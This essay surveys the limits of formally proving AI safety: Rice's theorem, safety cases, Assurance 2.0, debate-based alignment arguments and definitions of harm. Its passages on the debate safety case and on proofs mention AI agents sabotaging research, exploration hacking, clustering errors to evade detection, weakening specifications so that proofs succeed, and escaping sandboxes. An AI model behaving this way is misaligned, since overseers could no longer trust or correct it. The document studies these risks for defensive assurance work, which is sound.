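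A theorem needs a fixed statement, so nobody could prove once and for all that a system meets a specification that keeps changing. Engineers could still prove something about how the specification changes, for example that no revision takes effect until a named committee has approved it. This would be an artefact claim about the code that controls revisions, and it wouldn't show that the committee chooses well.

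### Working without the perfect definition

Someone who still wants a theorem can define a replacement for the ordinary word. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this *explication* and discussed it at length in 1950. The new concept has to be exact, useful, and similar enough to the old one to do its job. In his example, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of a fish, which used to include whales, with one that excludes them, because they could state many more general truths about the new category.

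The hospital could explicate "lost record" as "a record that staff can't restore within 24 hours in a form that matches its stored fingerprint". This definition settles the case of the unreadable format, and engineers can prove things about it. But it doesn't cover a record filed under the wrong patient's name, which the doctor looking for it would call lost. Such cases may be rare in ordinary use, but a system that optimises for the definition may produce them more often. Proposed definitions of harm in terms of cause and effect are also explications, so they may leave out cases in the same way.

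*Supervaluation*, which Kit Fine developed as an account of vague language in 1975, avoids the need to choose a single definition. A statement counts as true if it is true under every admissible way of making its words precise. Suppose regulators think reasonable care is compatible with any reaction time from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, any acceleration before reacting from 0 to 2, any braking by the car behind from 4 to 6, and any limit on the front car's braking from 6 to 8. The most lenient combination requires a gap of 10 metres and the strictest requires 73.4. A car that stays at least 73.4 metres back is therefore safe on every reading. The lane becomes less useful, though, because it now carries about 920 cars an hour instead of 1,170.

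Supervaluation, which requires a statement to hold on every admissible reading of its terms, could prevent an agent from doing its task at all when the term is "manipulate". Leaving a frightening statistic out of a discharge letter is manipulative on one reading, because it keeps the patient from making an informed choice, while including it is manipulative on another, because it plays on fear. Every letter either includes the statistic or omits it, so an agent can satisfy both readings only by writing no letters. Supervaluation also doesn't remove open texture, because regulators have to list the admissible readings beforehand, and all of those readings may overlook the same unforeseen case.

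The remaining option is to prove something stricter than safety, as with the DNA synthesiser and its approved list. Engineers choose a set C of outputs that everyone agrees are safe and prove that the system never produces anything outside it. No one has to say exactly where safety ends, because C includes only clear cases. People still have to judge that everything in C is safe, but that is easier than defining safety.

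For discharge letters, C might contain every ten-sentence letter that can be built from 200 sentences a committee of doctors has approved. The committee can read all 200 sentences in an afternoon, but not the roughly 10²³ possible letters, some of which would tell the patient both to take a tablet every morning and to stop taking all tablets. If the committee approves 50 complete letters instead, it can read them all, but a patient whose case fits none of them has to wait for a doctor to write one.

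## The argument that no general method can verify safety

Once the doctors had defined "contradictory" exactly, they could use a program to search their 10²³ letters for contradictory instructions. But for some exactly defined questions, no program gives the correct answer in every case.

Suppose the hospital's agent writes its own maintenance scripts. The managers want a gatekeeper, a program that reads each script and decides whether running it would ever delete a patient record. No gatekeeper can be right about every script, even though "delete" here means one particular command and so has no open texture.

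### Rice's theorem

The *halting problem* is the task of deciding whether a program ever finishes on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every program and input. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second program's own code will finish, and then does the opposite.

Now take any program Q and any input w, and consider this script:

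simulate Q on w; if Q finishes, delete every record

The script only simulates Q, so Q can't delete anything itself. The script therefore deletes records if and only if Q finishes. A gatekeeper that classified every such script correctly would solve the halting problem, so no such gatekeeper exists.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Let Z be a program that runs forever without doing anything visible. Suppose Z lacks the property, and let A be a program that has it. (If Z has the property, the same argument works with an A that lacks it.) We can build a program that silently simulates Q on w and, if Q finishes, behaves exactly like A. If Q never finishes, the new program behaves like Z, so it has the property only if Q finishes. Anyone who could decide the property for every program could therefore decide whether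 Q finishes on w.

The theorem rules out

one procedure V such that, for every program p, V(p) is correct

but it leaves open

for this particular program p, a proof that p is safe

The proofs about seL4 and CompCert are of the second kind. Both are about programs in languages to which Rice's theorem applies.

A particular program can still be hard to judge. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, unsolved since 1742, is true, although a hospital would have no reason to run such a program.

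### What a rulebook can certify

In a preprint, Pérez-Acle gives a gatekeeper two rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones. Each rulebook can be any finite length, but every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. He asks whether each rulebook could cover all the programs it should and no others.

| Rule | Could a rulebook cover all violations? | Could one cover all compliant programs? |
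| --- | --- | --- |
| Never perform the forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged on the first T steps only | Yes | Yes, at a cost of about T steps |

One recorded deletion proves that a script deletes records, but no finite run without a deletion proves that it never will. No finite run can prove or disprove that a program eventually answers every request, because a program that has answered a million requests may ignore the next one, and a request that has waited a year may get an answer tomorrow.

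One can even write a safe script that a given rulebook fails to certify. The script searches for evidence that the rulebook certifies it, and deletes every record if it finds any. If the rulebook never certifies an unsafe script, the search never succeeds. The script then deletes nothing, so it is safe but has no certificate.

These proofs assume unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. A machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states. If a script runs for that many steps without a deletion, it must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever without deleting anything. A computer could therefore answer the question in principle, but one kilobyte of memory already allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states.

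Pérez-Acle also proves that no shortcut works for every script. If scripts may run for T steps, a checker that is always right must spend almost T steps on some of them, because a script can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what it predicts. In the worst case, checking a script beforehand is no faster than running it in a sandbox. Perfect checking is therefore possible on real machines, but too slow to be practical.

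The worst case may be rare. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and found that 1.6 per cent of those he could classify were unsafe. Among the longest programs (24 instructions), a trial run of eight steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones. A run of 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. But random programs are a poor guide to what an AI agent would write, and an agent trying to get past the gatekeeper would have reason to write programs that are hard to check.

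### Infallible, complete and tractable

A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies an unsafe system, *complete* if it certifies every safe one, and *tractable* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. In another preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no verifier can be all three for AI systems that can perform any computation and rewrite their own code.

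He concedes that exhaustive search can settle a question about one fixed, finite machine, but objects that the search can take impossibly long for the worst specifications in a very expressive logic. He also shows that no procedure exists if the guarantee has to cover finite machines of every possible size.

Neither premise fits the hospital well, because it has one server and can choose a specification that is easy to check. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a self-modifying system might turn into any of those other machines. But such a system can't use more memory than it has available, so it could become only a finite, though enormous, number of machines.

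His proof doesn't establish his further claim that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can tell whether a system known to be safe will remain safe after its next modification. Those conditions allow an update rule that replaces every program with the same unsafe program, and under that rule an algorithm that always answers no would be correct. He does prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the update changes it from safe to unsafe or from unsafe to safe.

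Engineers can also choose update rules that make it easy to determine whether an agent will remain safe after an update. For example, if the rules let the agent rewrite its own model but not the sandbox around it, a containment theorem that holds for every model will still hold after the update.

### Tests that an unsafe system passes

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), also a preprint, includes a theorem whose premises fit real systems much better. For any finite set of tests, some policy passes all of them and fails catastrophically on an input outside the set. The proof constructs such a policy, and the construction requires only that there are more possible inputs than tests and that the system can treat one input differently from the rest. Language models meet both conditions.

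The theorem doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce such a policy. It is also a reason to use proofs where they are possible.

### Claims that go beyond the proofs

Yao then calls perfect safety through machine learning "logically impossible", but the supporting theorems are much weaker than that. One theorem is that if only one of N possible behaviours is safe, the safe share is 1/N. Developers don't choose policies at random, so a small share doesn't show that they can't find a safe one. Working sorting programs are likewise a tiny fraction of all strings of characters, but students can write them.

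Yao also claims that the robustly safe settings of a ReLU network have measure zero, so a random draw has zero probability of hitting one. A network with a single unit is a counterexample. Let y = ReLU(wx), with x between 0 and 1, and require that y never exceeds 10. Every weight w up to 10 is safe. In Yao's own experiment, about 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372 per cent) met the chosen safety threshold. Yao treats this as support for the measure-zero claim, but it is evidence only that safe policies were rare in that experiment.

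In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) applies Gödel's incompleteness theorem to filters that block forbidden prompts, and concludes that every filter will let some harmful prompts through. But his proof shows that it is true and unprovable that every program which outputs a certain prompt is longer than n bits. This is a fact about how far the prompt can be compressed, which a filter doesn't need to know to recognise a request for a bomb recipe. A filter that blocks every prompt, though not useful, is also a counterexample to his conclusion.

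In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses several of these impossibility results to argue that general guarantees of alignment are unattainable, but accepts that the results concern the worst case and don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

### Rejecting some safe programs

A verifier can avoid the problem by giving up completeness. Many programming languages already do this with a *type checker*, which rejects programs that might, for instance, add a number to a word. It would reject this one:

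if 2 + 2 = 5, print 1 + "hello"; otherwise, print "hello"

A type checker may reject a harmless program because it contains a faulty addition in a branch that never runs. The checker doesn't try to work out which branch will run. A sound type checker always finishes and accepts no program that can make this kind of error, but it also rejects some safe programs. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a checker, because the theorem applies only to methods that are right about every program.

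According to Pérez-Acle, such a gatekeeper needs a checkable set of programs that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. Programs that are safe but not essential can be inside or outside the set. One of his examples is eBPF, which loads small programs into the core of an operating system only if its verifier can prove them safe. Another is *proof-carrying code*, where whoever submits a program must also supply the proof that it is safe.

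A check can rule out every unsafe program if it also rejects some safe ones, and how many it rejects depends on how crude it is. Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine of a simple type with three to five states. A check that rejected any machine containing the forbidden operation, even where that operation could never run, accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3 per cent of those with five.

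The hospital may be able to accept a check that rejects some safe scripts. It could reject every script that contains a delete command or a loop without a fixed limit, and the agent would have to rewrite any safe script that broke this rule. Someone would still have to approve any deletion the hospital needed.

### Designing systems so that proofs exist

Omohundro, who proposed provably compliant hardware with Tegmark, thinks the halting problem is the wrong thing to worry about, because engineers can design software to be provably safe instead of trying to verify arbitrary software. This is a good reply for the code around a model, since a programmer who can't prove that a loop ends can usually rewrite it with a counter that limits how many times it runs.

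The wording of a requirement can also help. Pérez-Acle suggests requiring a visible action that a finite record can establish, such as "the script writes to the audit log before it does anything else." A finite record is enough here because nothing the script does later can change what it did first.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues apply the same idea to AI systems in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025). They propose building systems from parts with proven properties and requiring every system to halt. An agent that calls a language model in a loop might run forever even though each call finishes, so they would add a counter that forces the agent into a final state.

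They also suggest a reward that shrinks with time, so that the system eventually loses more by continuing than it could gain. This guarantees a halt only if the system maximises that reward, and they say nobody can verify that sort of claim for an arbitrary AI. A counter outside the model doesn't depend on that claim.

Safety is decidable for a program that always halts if its inputs also have a maximum length, because every input can then be tested. Melo and colleagues write as if halting alone were enough. But a script could take a number n, simulate program Q for n steps, and delete every record if Q has finished by then. This script halts for every n, but it is safe for every n only if Q never finishes, which no general method can determine. In the paper's neural network example, the inputs have a fixed length of L bits, so there are 2ᴸ cases to check. Melo and colleagues acknowledge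 that such a search is intractable, and that halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make a system aligned.

Its more practical proposal is a filter. A function J checks each input and output, and if J rejects the output, the system returns a fixed output that J accepts. Every output then passes J, whatever the network does, and engineers can prove this without analysing the network's weights. But they have to write J first, and nobody knows how to write one for a discharge letter.

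Designing a system to be easy to verify is a weaker reply for the trained model itself, because training sets the weights and nobody arranges them to make proofs easy. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, studied a simplified form of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They proved that deciding whether such a network accepts any input at all is EXPSPACE-complete. Under standard assumptions, every method therefore needs time doubly exponential in the size of the network in the worst case. Verifying ReLU networks, which is NP-complete, needs at most exponential time.

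The result holds for networks that use fixed-precision numbers, as real hardware does, but it allows inputs of any length. In the hardest cases, the shortest input that the network accepts has a length of roughly 2 to the power 2ᴺ, where N grows with the length of the network's description. For N = 10, that is a 309-digit number of tokens, far more than any model could read. Limiting the input length removes these cases, though it can still leave too many prompts to check one by one.

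Verifiers can still prove that some trained networks never give a particular answer, as they have for the ACAS Xu networks. But no method is sure to determine in a reasonable time whether an arbitrary trained model has an arbitrary property. Someone who needs a proof may have to change the system until the property can be proved.

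## The view that proofs are parts of a larger safety argument

If the hospital does change its software until a proof exists, the theorem will cover only one part of the system, and managers will still have to make a decision about the whole system. Engineers in other industries already face this problem. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* gives the example of British military contractors, who have to write a *safety case* and maintain it for the life of the contract. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. People who take this approach to AI treat a theorem as one piece of evidence for safety and look for other evidence that its assumptions are true.

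### How a case fits together

A safety case starts from a top-level claim, such as "the agent is safe enough to maintain the records server for a year". The writers break it into sub-claims and keep breaking those down until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. The hospital's first sub-claims might be that the agent can't destroy the last copy of a record, that it can't send records outside the hospital, and that staff will notice and undo its other mistakes.

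The writers also have to explain why these sub-claims are enough and support that explanation, since a doctor might act on an altered record before anyone noticed the mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call a condition of this kind a *side-claim* and think side-claims are often the main source of remaining doubt.

Suppose programmers put a small program, the gate, between the agent and the disks, and prove that it enforces the rule about deleting only records with a confirmed backup. This proof supports the first sub-claim if three assumptions hold:

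- the specification covers every command that can destroy a record, including overwriting;
- every command reaches the disks through the gate;
- staff can restore any copy that the backup system has confirmed.

Each assumption needs different evidence. Reviewers can look for commands that the specification missed, testers can try to reach the disks by another route, and staff can restore a sample of copies.

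Rushby (2016) treats formal verification as evidence in this sense, not as part of the argument. His lecture slides list questions that the writer of a case has to answer about any proof, most of them about the proof's trusted base.

### Adding up the doubts

Suppose the managers put the chance that each assumption is false at 2, 3 and 5 per cent. The proof fails to support its sub-claim if any of them is false, so

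doubt ≤ 2% + 3% + 5% = 10%

The doubt reaches 10 per cent if the assumptions never fail together. It is 9.7 per cent if they fail independently, and 5 per cent if the two less doubtful assumptions fail only when the third also fails.

The 2, 3 and 5 are somebody's judgement. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect expert judgement to remain part of such cases, because people can rarely be certain that a safety claim is true.

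The managers could add a second piece of evidence, such as a long trial on a copy of the server in which a monitoring program counts lost records. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the trial would show no lost records even if the agent could destroy last copies. If the proof also has a 10 per cent chance of being misleading, and the two chances are independent, the chance that the proof and the trial both mislead is 1 per cent.

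But perhaps the monitoring program counts a record as safe whenever the backup system has confirmed a copy. The trial then shares the proof's third assumption. If that accounts for half of the trial's 10 per cent, and the other causes are independent, the chance that both mislead is

0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05/0.95)² ≈ 0.053

or 5.3 per cent. If everything that could make the proof misleading would make the trial misleading too, the figure stays at 10 per cent and the trial adds nothing.

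### Proof and testing as two legs

A British defence standard once suggested safety cases with two legs, a logical proof of correctness and statistical testing. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, asked how much confidence the second leg adds. They modelled a safety system that must fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. If testers see 4,602 demands without a failure, a simple calculation gives 99 per cent confidence that the system meets this requirement, provided that the test oracle, which decides whether each result is correct, makes no mistakes.

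A single mistake in the specification can undermine both legs, because engineers prove the program correct against the specification and usually derive the oracle from it too. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, the specification has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, the proof succeeds and all 4,602 tests pass. The remaining doubt is 0.022 per cent if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, but 9.8 per cent, more than 400 times as high, if the oracle is always wrong in those cases.

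Here are three further examples in which mistakes in the specification and the oracle tend to occur together:

| Chance that the specification is right (same for the oracle) | Doubt with proof only | Doubt with tests only | Doubt with both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| 60% | 18% | 14% | 12% |
| 40% | 23% | 20% | 19% |

Multiplying the doubts in the first row would give 0.9 per cent, a seventh of the correct figure. The second leg helps more in another of their examples, where each leg alone leaves 12 per cent doubt and the two together leave 4.5 per cent.

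Adding a successful proof can even reduce confidence in a system. In an extreme example, an imaginary expert starts out 80 per cent confident in the system, and 10,006 tests without a failure raise this to 99.96 per cent. A successful proof then lowers it to 96.7 per cent. The expert had thought that the program probably contained at least one fault, so a proof against a correct specification had less than a 1 per cent chance of succeeding. In this example, a proof against a wrong specification always succeeds. The success therefore raises the expert's estimate of the chance that the specification is wrong from about 0.04 to 3.7 per cent.

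Littlewood and Wright admit that some of the numbers behind this example look unrealistic, and they leave open whether the effect occurs in practice. The reasoning is still relevant to AI-written proofs, because agents sometimes weaken a specification until it is trivial. A surprisingly easy proof is therefore a reason to reread the specification.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for keeping weak reasoning out of safety cases. The people who write a case want it to succeed, so they tend to interpret evidence in its favour. The method's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), therefore calls for a systematic, documented search for *defeaters*, specific reasons why a claim, a step or a piece of evidence might be wrong. The writers can also construct a *countercase*, a case for the opposite conclusion.

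Reviewers first check that each claim follows from the claims below it. They then look for defeaters, and quantify their confidence only after that. They want an argument that is *indefeasible*, meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict.

Some doubts about a safety argument always remain. For example, an automatic analysis of the gate's code might produce warnings that it can't resolve, and the people who review these by hand might make mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby accept such *residual doubts* if the risk from each is below a set threshold. Any doubt with a higher risk is a defeater that engineers have to deal with. Small doubts can also add up, so whoever writes the argument has to count them. Ten unresolved warnings might be acceptable when 100 would not be.

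For the numerical part, Bloomfield and Rushby used to multiply the confidence in the sub-claims or add up the doubts at every step. They no longer recommend either for general use, because both give a very low figure for the top claim of any large case, almost regardless of the argument. The right formula depends on how the sub-claims work together. Suppose three sub-claims have confidence of 90, 85 and 80 per cent:

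| How the sub-claims support the claim above | Confidence in that claim |
| --- | --- |
| All three must hold, and nobody knows how the doubts overlap | At least 55% |
| All three must hold, and the doubts are independent | 61.2% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the risk | 85% |
| Each addresses the whole claim, but they overlap completely | 90% |
| Each addresses the whole claim, and the doubts are independent | 99.7% |

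A proof's assumptions belong in the first two rows because the proof needs all of them. A proof and a trial of the same property fall somewhere between the last two rows.

Barrett and colleagues estimated confidence in the claim that a company would take a dangerous AI function offline within a week. The company would have to detect a new kind of cyber attack within a day, revise its safety case within five days and remove the system within one more. The estimates for the three steps were 48, 81 and 56 per cent. Each step depends on the one before, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the estimates and get 22 per cent.

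Bloomfield and Rushby's treatment of side-claims is less convincing. In one example, testing gives 95 per cent confidence in a claim and code analysis gives 90 per cent. The combined confidence is 99.5 per cent if the two methods are independent, but the reviewers are only 90 per cent sure of that side-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore multiply 99.5 per cent by 90 per cent and get just under 90 per cent, which is less than testing gave by itself. This seems too pessimistic, because the testing would still support the claim even if the two methods overlapped completely.

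### Whether to formalise the argument too

Rushby has also suggested that software for checking proofs could help to check the safety argument itself. Some evidence suggests that people check these arguments badly. Greenwell and colleagues found logical fallacies in all three industrial safety cases they examined, and the two reviewers of each case differed considerably in the flaws they noticed. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes software for this purpose, which applies logic programming to Assurance 2.0 cases.

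Graydon doubts that formalising the argument is worthwhile. He surveyed 20 papers that proposed some version of it. Few explicitly claimed benefits, and none gave substantial evidence for them. Managers, operators and safety inspectors need to read a safety case, and many of them can't read formal logic.

He also points out that making an argument deductive may only move the doubt to a premise. Most cases contain a step like "the engineers searched properly for hazards and dealt with every hazard they found, so they have dealt with every hazard." The conclusion could be false, because a proper search can still miss something. Replacing "the engineers searched properly for hazards" with "the engineers found every hazard" makes the step valid, but the new premise is doubtful.

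Greenwell's findings show that reviewers miss fallacies, but not that the fallacies a machine could catch are the ones that lead to accidents. A machine that checks logic also can't detect a hazard that someone forgot to include.

Formal proofs can be part of a larger safety argument. In work that Graydon describes, Denney and colleagues automatically turned proofs about a system's source code into parts of a safety argument, then joined them to parts that people had written using traditional safety analysis.

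### A safety case that relies on debate

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has outlined a safety case in which theorems are central. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI company that uses an agent slightly more capable than people to do AI research. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results that nobody can check.

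The company would train the agent through debates between two AI players, with a human or a model of a human as judge. A simple version of the game shows what mathematicians can prove about it. Suppose a claim is true exactly when ten supporting claims are all true, each of those depends on ten more in the same way, and so on for ten levels. Alice asserts the top claim. At each level Bob chooses one supporting claim to dispute, and the judge rules only on the last claim he disputes.

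If the top claim is true, every path leads to a true claim, so Alice wins. If it is false, Bob can win by following false claims to the bottom, because each false claim above the bottom has at least one false claim below it. So with perfect play, one ruling gives the same answer as checking all ten billion claims at the bottom.

Real players might not be able to find the false claim. An *obfuscated argument* contains a flaw, but finding it would take more computing than either player has. Buhl and colleagues were optimistic about a version of debate meant to address this, called prover-estimator debate, but still listed it as an open question. In this version, Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and Bob assigns each a probability, under rules meant to make obfuscation a losing strategy.

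Their case also depends on whether training reaches an *equilibrium*, a state in which neither player could do noticeably better by changing its policy. The main steps have very different kinds of support:

| Step | Support | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Players with realistic computing power can be in equilibrium | A proof | Theorem about the game |
| In equilibrium, debate gives nearly the same answers as judging every branch | A proof for the chosen rules | Theorem about the game |
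| Training has levelled off | Reward has nearly stopped rising | Empirical |
| Judges make few systematic errors | Trial debates, and tests of the models that imitate human judges | Empirical |
| The error rate stays low during use | Continued training, with checks that it works properly | Empirical |
| Training levelled off at the right equilibrium | No reliable method yet | Neither yet |
| Small changes in the probabilities don't change the answer | Left blank | Neither yet |

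Both theorems could be true while training produced players that play badly. The most serious possible cause is *exploration hacking*, where a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. Training would level off, but only because the model was holding back. The company would need an *exploration guarantee*, evidence that the model isn't passing up much higher rewards. Buhl and colleagues prefer this to looking for "scheming", which is hard to define, but they don't yet know how to obtain such a guarantee.

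Judging every branch might not lead to the truth either. An argument can use one word in two senses on different branches, and a judge who sees only the end of a branch wouldn't notice.

Continued training has a theorem of its own. Let ρ be the most harm that a single decision can do, k the number of steps between rounds of training, and T the total number of steps. With a perfect training signal, the total loss compared with an aligned system grows no faster than ρk√T. If the signal is wrong in a fraction ε′ of cases, the bound becomes, apart from constant factors,

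ρk√T + ρε′T

With k = 1 and ε′ = 0.001, the two terms are equal after a million steps. After 100 million steps, the second is ten times the first, so in the long run mistakes in the training signal matter more than the delay before the agent learns from them.

The last part of the case is that sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent can commit in one run. Suppose sabotage takes ten, and the agent performs 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, so it averages one error per run. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million. But an agent would have the same average if it made no errors in nine runs and ten in the next, and an agent trying to sabotage the research would group its errors like this. The company therefore also needs evidence that the agent can't choose when to make them.

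Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet make a strong argument on this basis. Their case also applies only to settings where a few bad actions can't do great damage, and they doubt that the most dangerous systems will be used only in such settings.

### Starting the case before training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for departing from the safety engineering practice they are based on. Safety engineers use a case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while AI researchers have mostly written arguments to justify a finished model.

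OpenAI's September 2026 statement *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applies the idea at an earlier stage, during training. After its agents got onto the internet in July, the company had tightened its sandboxes and network access and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

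A safety case for a training run could include a containment theorem, because the proof holds for every model, including one that doesn't exist yet and so can't be tested. The theorem would support the sub-claim that the model can't reach the internet during training, but not a claim about what the model will do after release.

### When a proof makes the rest look better

Critics worry that proving one component makes people too confident in the whole case. A regulator who reads that the hospital's gate is "formally verified" may examine the rest less carefully. Graydon and Holloway showed that averaging confidence across sub-claims can also make people overconfident. If 19 sub-claims have 99 per cent confidence and the twentieth has 10 per cent, the average is still about 95 per cent.

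Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would stop such a case before anyone calculated an average, because reviewers first have to judge every sub-claim true and wouldn't accept one with 10 per cent confidence. This deals with obvious weaknesses, but optimistic reviewers might accept a sub-claim at 80 per cent. When an argument needs all of its sub-claims, the confidence it provides can't exceed that of the weakest, even if all the others are proved. The debate case, for example, can't be stronger than the evidence against exploration hacking.

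Graydon and Holloway also showed that an average depends on how the writers divide up the case. Two sub-claims at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent. If the writers split the first into ten parts and give each 95 per cent, the average rises to 90.9. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that each part would deserve less confidence than the whole, because a tenth of a test campaign is weaker evidence than all of it. This answer doesn't work for proofs, because when a theorem is divided into lemmas, each lemma is at least as certain as the theorem. Bloomfield and Rushby's formula allows sub-claims to have different weights, though, so reviewers can avoid the problem if they weight each one according to how much of the risk it covers.

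## Whether harm and danger can be defined

A safety case usually includes the claim that the system does no harm, and nobody can prove that without a definition of harm. Ordinary usage doesn't supply one because it leaves open whether some cases count as harm. Researchers have written several exact definitions since the 1990s, but each can be applied only after someone has filled in important parts of it.

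### A list of things to leave alone

In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Weld and Etzioni asked how a planning program could obey Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of their examples, a software agent deletes irreplaceable files because it has to free disk space.

Their solution leaves harm itself undefined. Instead, the user writes down conditions that the agent must not disturb. For the disk, let C(f) mean "file f is on a backup tape, or f still exists". Let W₀ be the state of the world when the agent receives its command, and Wⱼ the state after its jth action. A plan of n actions satisfies the constraint *dont-disturb*(C) if

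for every f and every j from 1 to n: if C(f) is true in W₀, then C(f) is true in Wⱼ

Before the planner adds an action, it checks each effect of the action against each constraint. Deleting a file violates this constraint unless the file is on tape, so the planner has to archive the file first or find another way to free the space. If it can do neither, it refuses the command. A weaker constraint, *restore*(C), requires only that C is true again when the plan ends. For example, it would make the agent recompress any files it had to open. A dont-disturb constraint overrides the user's command, and the command overrides a restore constraint.

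These constraints never contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. But if a doctor creates a record an hour after the command, the constraint doesn't protect it, because C was false of that record in W₀. Weld and Etzioni exclude this case by assuming that only the agent changes the world, that it knows the whole initial state, and that it can predict every effect of its actions. They offered the scheme as an illustration. It works well for harms that someone has thought to list, but an agent that obeys the disk constraint could still email every file to a stranger.

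### Worse off than otherwise

A definition can cover harms that nobody has listed by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. According to the *counterfactual comparative account*, which is popular among philosophers, an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. Let a be the action and ā a default action, such as giving no treatment. Let u(a) and u(ā) be the person's *utility*, a number for how well off they are, after each action in otherwise identical circumstances. Then

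harm of a = expected value of max(0, u(ā) − u(a))

benefit of a = expected value of max(0, u(a) − u(ā))

The benefit of one action compared with another, minus its harm, always equals the difference in their expected utility. A decision-maker who looks only at expected utility therefore can't distinguish an action that helps some people and hurts nobody from one that helps more people and hurts a few, if the net benefit is the same.

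The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Drug A cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Drug B cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction.

| Share of all patients | Drug A | Drug B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survive | 60% + (40% × 50%) = 80% | 80% |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 30% | 50% × 80% = 40% |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0% | 50% × 20% = 10% |

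Both drugs raise survival by 30 percentage points, but only B kills people who would have recovered without treatment. Richens and colleagues report that doctors prefer A, and the formula gives a reason for that preference.

The 10 per cent figure assumes that the allergy is equally common among patients who would have recovered untreated and patients who would have died. If every allergic patient would have recovered untreated, the figure is 20 per cent, and if none would have, it is zero. No clinical trial can directly show which figure is right, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it. The figure of zero for drug A also depends on knowing how the drug works, since a trial that recorded only deaths would give the same results for both drugs.

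This complicates proofs about outcomes. The Markov model of the hospital's backups gives the chance of each next state, but it doesn't determine what would have happened to the same record if the agent had acted differently. To work that out, engineers need a *causal model*, a set of equations that calculate each variable from its causes, including hidden ones such as an allergy. Without these equations, they can still prove an upper limit on the harm. Drug B can't have killed more than 20 per cent of patients, because only 20 per cent died. From the trial results alone, the limit for drug A is also 20 per cent.

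### A theorem about systems that maximise utility

Most machine learning systems maximise what Richens and colleagues call a *factual* objective, which depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. Profit, user ratings and expected utility are examples. An action is *strictly harmful* if some other action gives the user at least as much expected utility and causes less harm.

The paper's broadest theorem covers every factual objective. It requires at least two actions besides the default, and a user who sometimes cares more about the outcome than about which action the system took. Under these conditions, there is always some change in how actions lead to outcomes that makes the objective allow a strictly harmful choice. Retraining the system in the changed environment doesn't prevent this if the objective stays the same.

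The version of the theorem for systems that maximise the user's own expected utility applies only to ties, because an action with the highest expected utility can be strictly harmful only when another action has exactly the same expected utility. For instance, a drug that saves ten patients in 100 and kills ten others gives the same expected survival as no treatment, so a system that maximises expected survival could choose either. Exact ties must be rare, but near-ties may be common. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a dose slightly below the most effective one cut the expected harm by 90 per cent and the benefit by only 2 per cent. The version for other objectives isn't restricted to ties, but it doesn't show how likely the damaging change is.

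They propose subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, where λ measures aversion to causing harm. They prove that maximising this adjusted utility never leads to a strictly harmful action if λ is above zero. Someone still has to choose λ. In another example, an AI assistant can either multiply an investor's stake by up to 20 or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. Multiplying by 20 has an expected harm of about $158, yet the assistant does it unless λ is at least about 12.

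### When a second cause was waiting

Suppose the hospital's agent wipes the only disk that holds a record, and a minute later a fire destroys the disk. The record would have been lost anyway, so the simple comparison gives a harm of zero, but most people would say the agent destroyed the record. Philosophers call such cases *preemption*. Partly because of them, Ben Bradley called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed giving it up.

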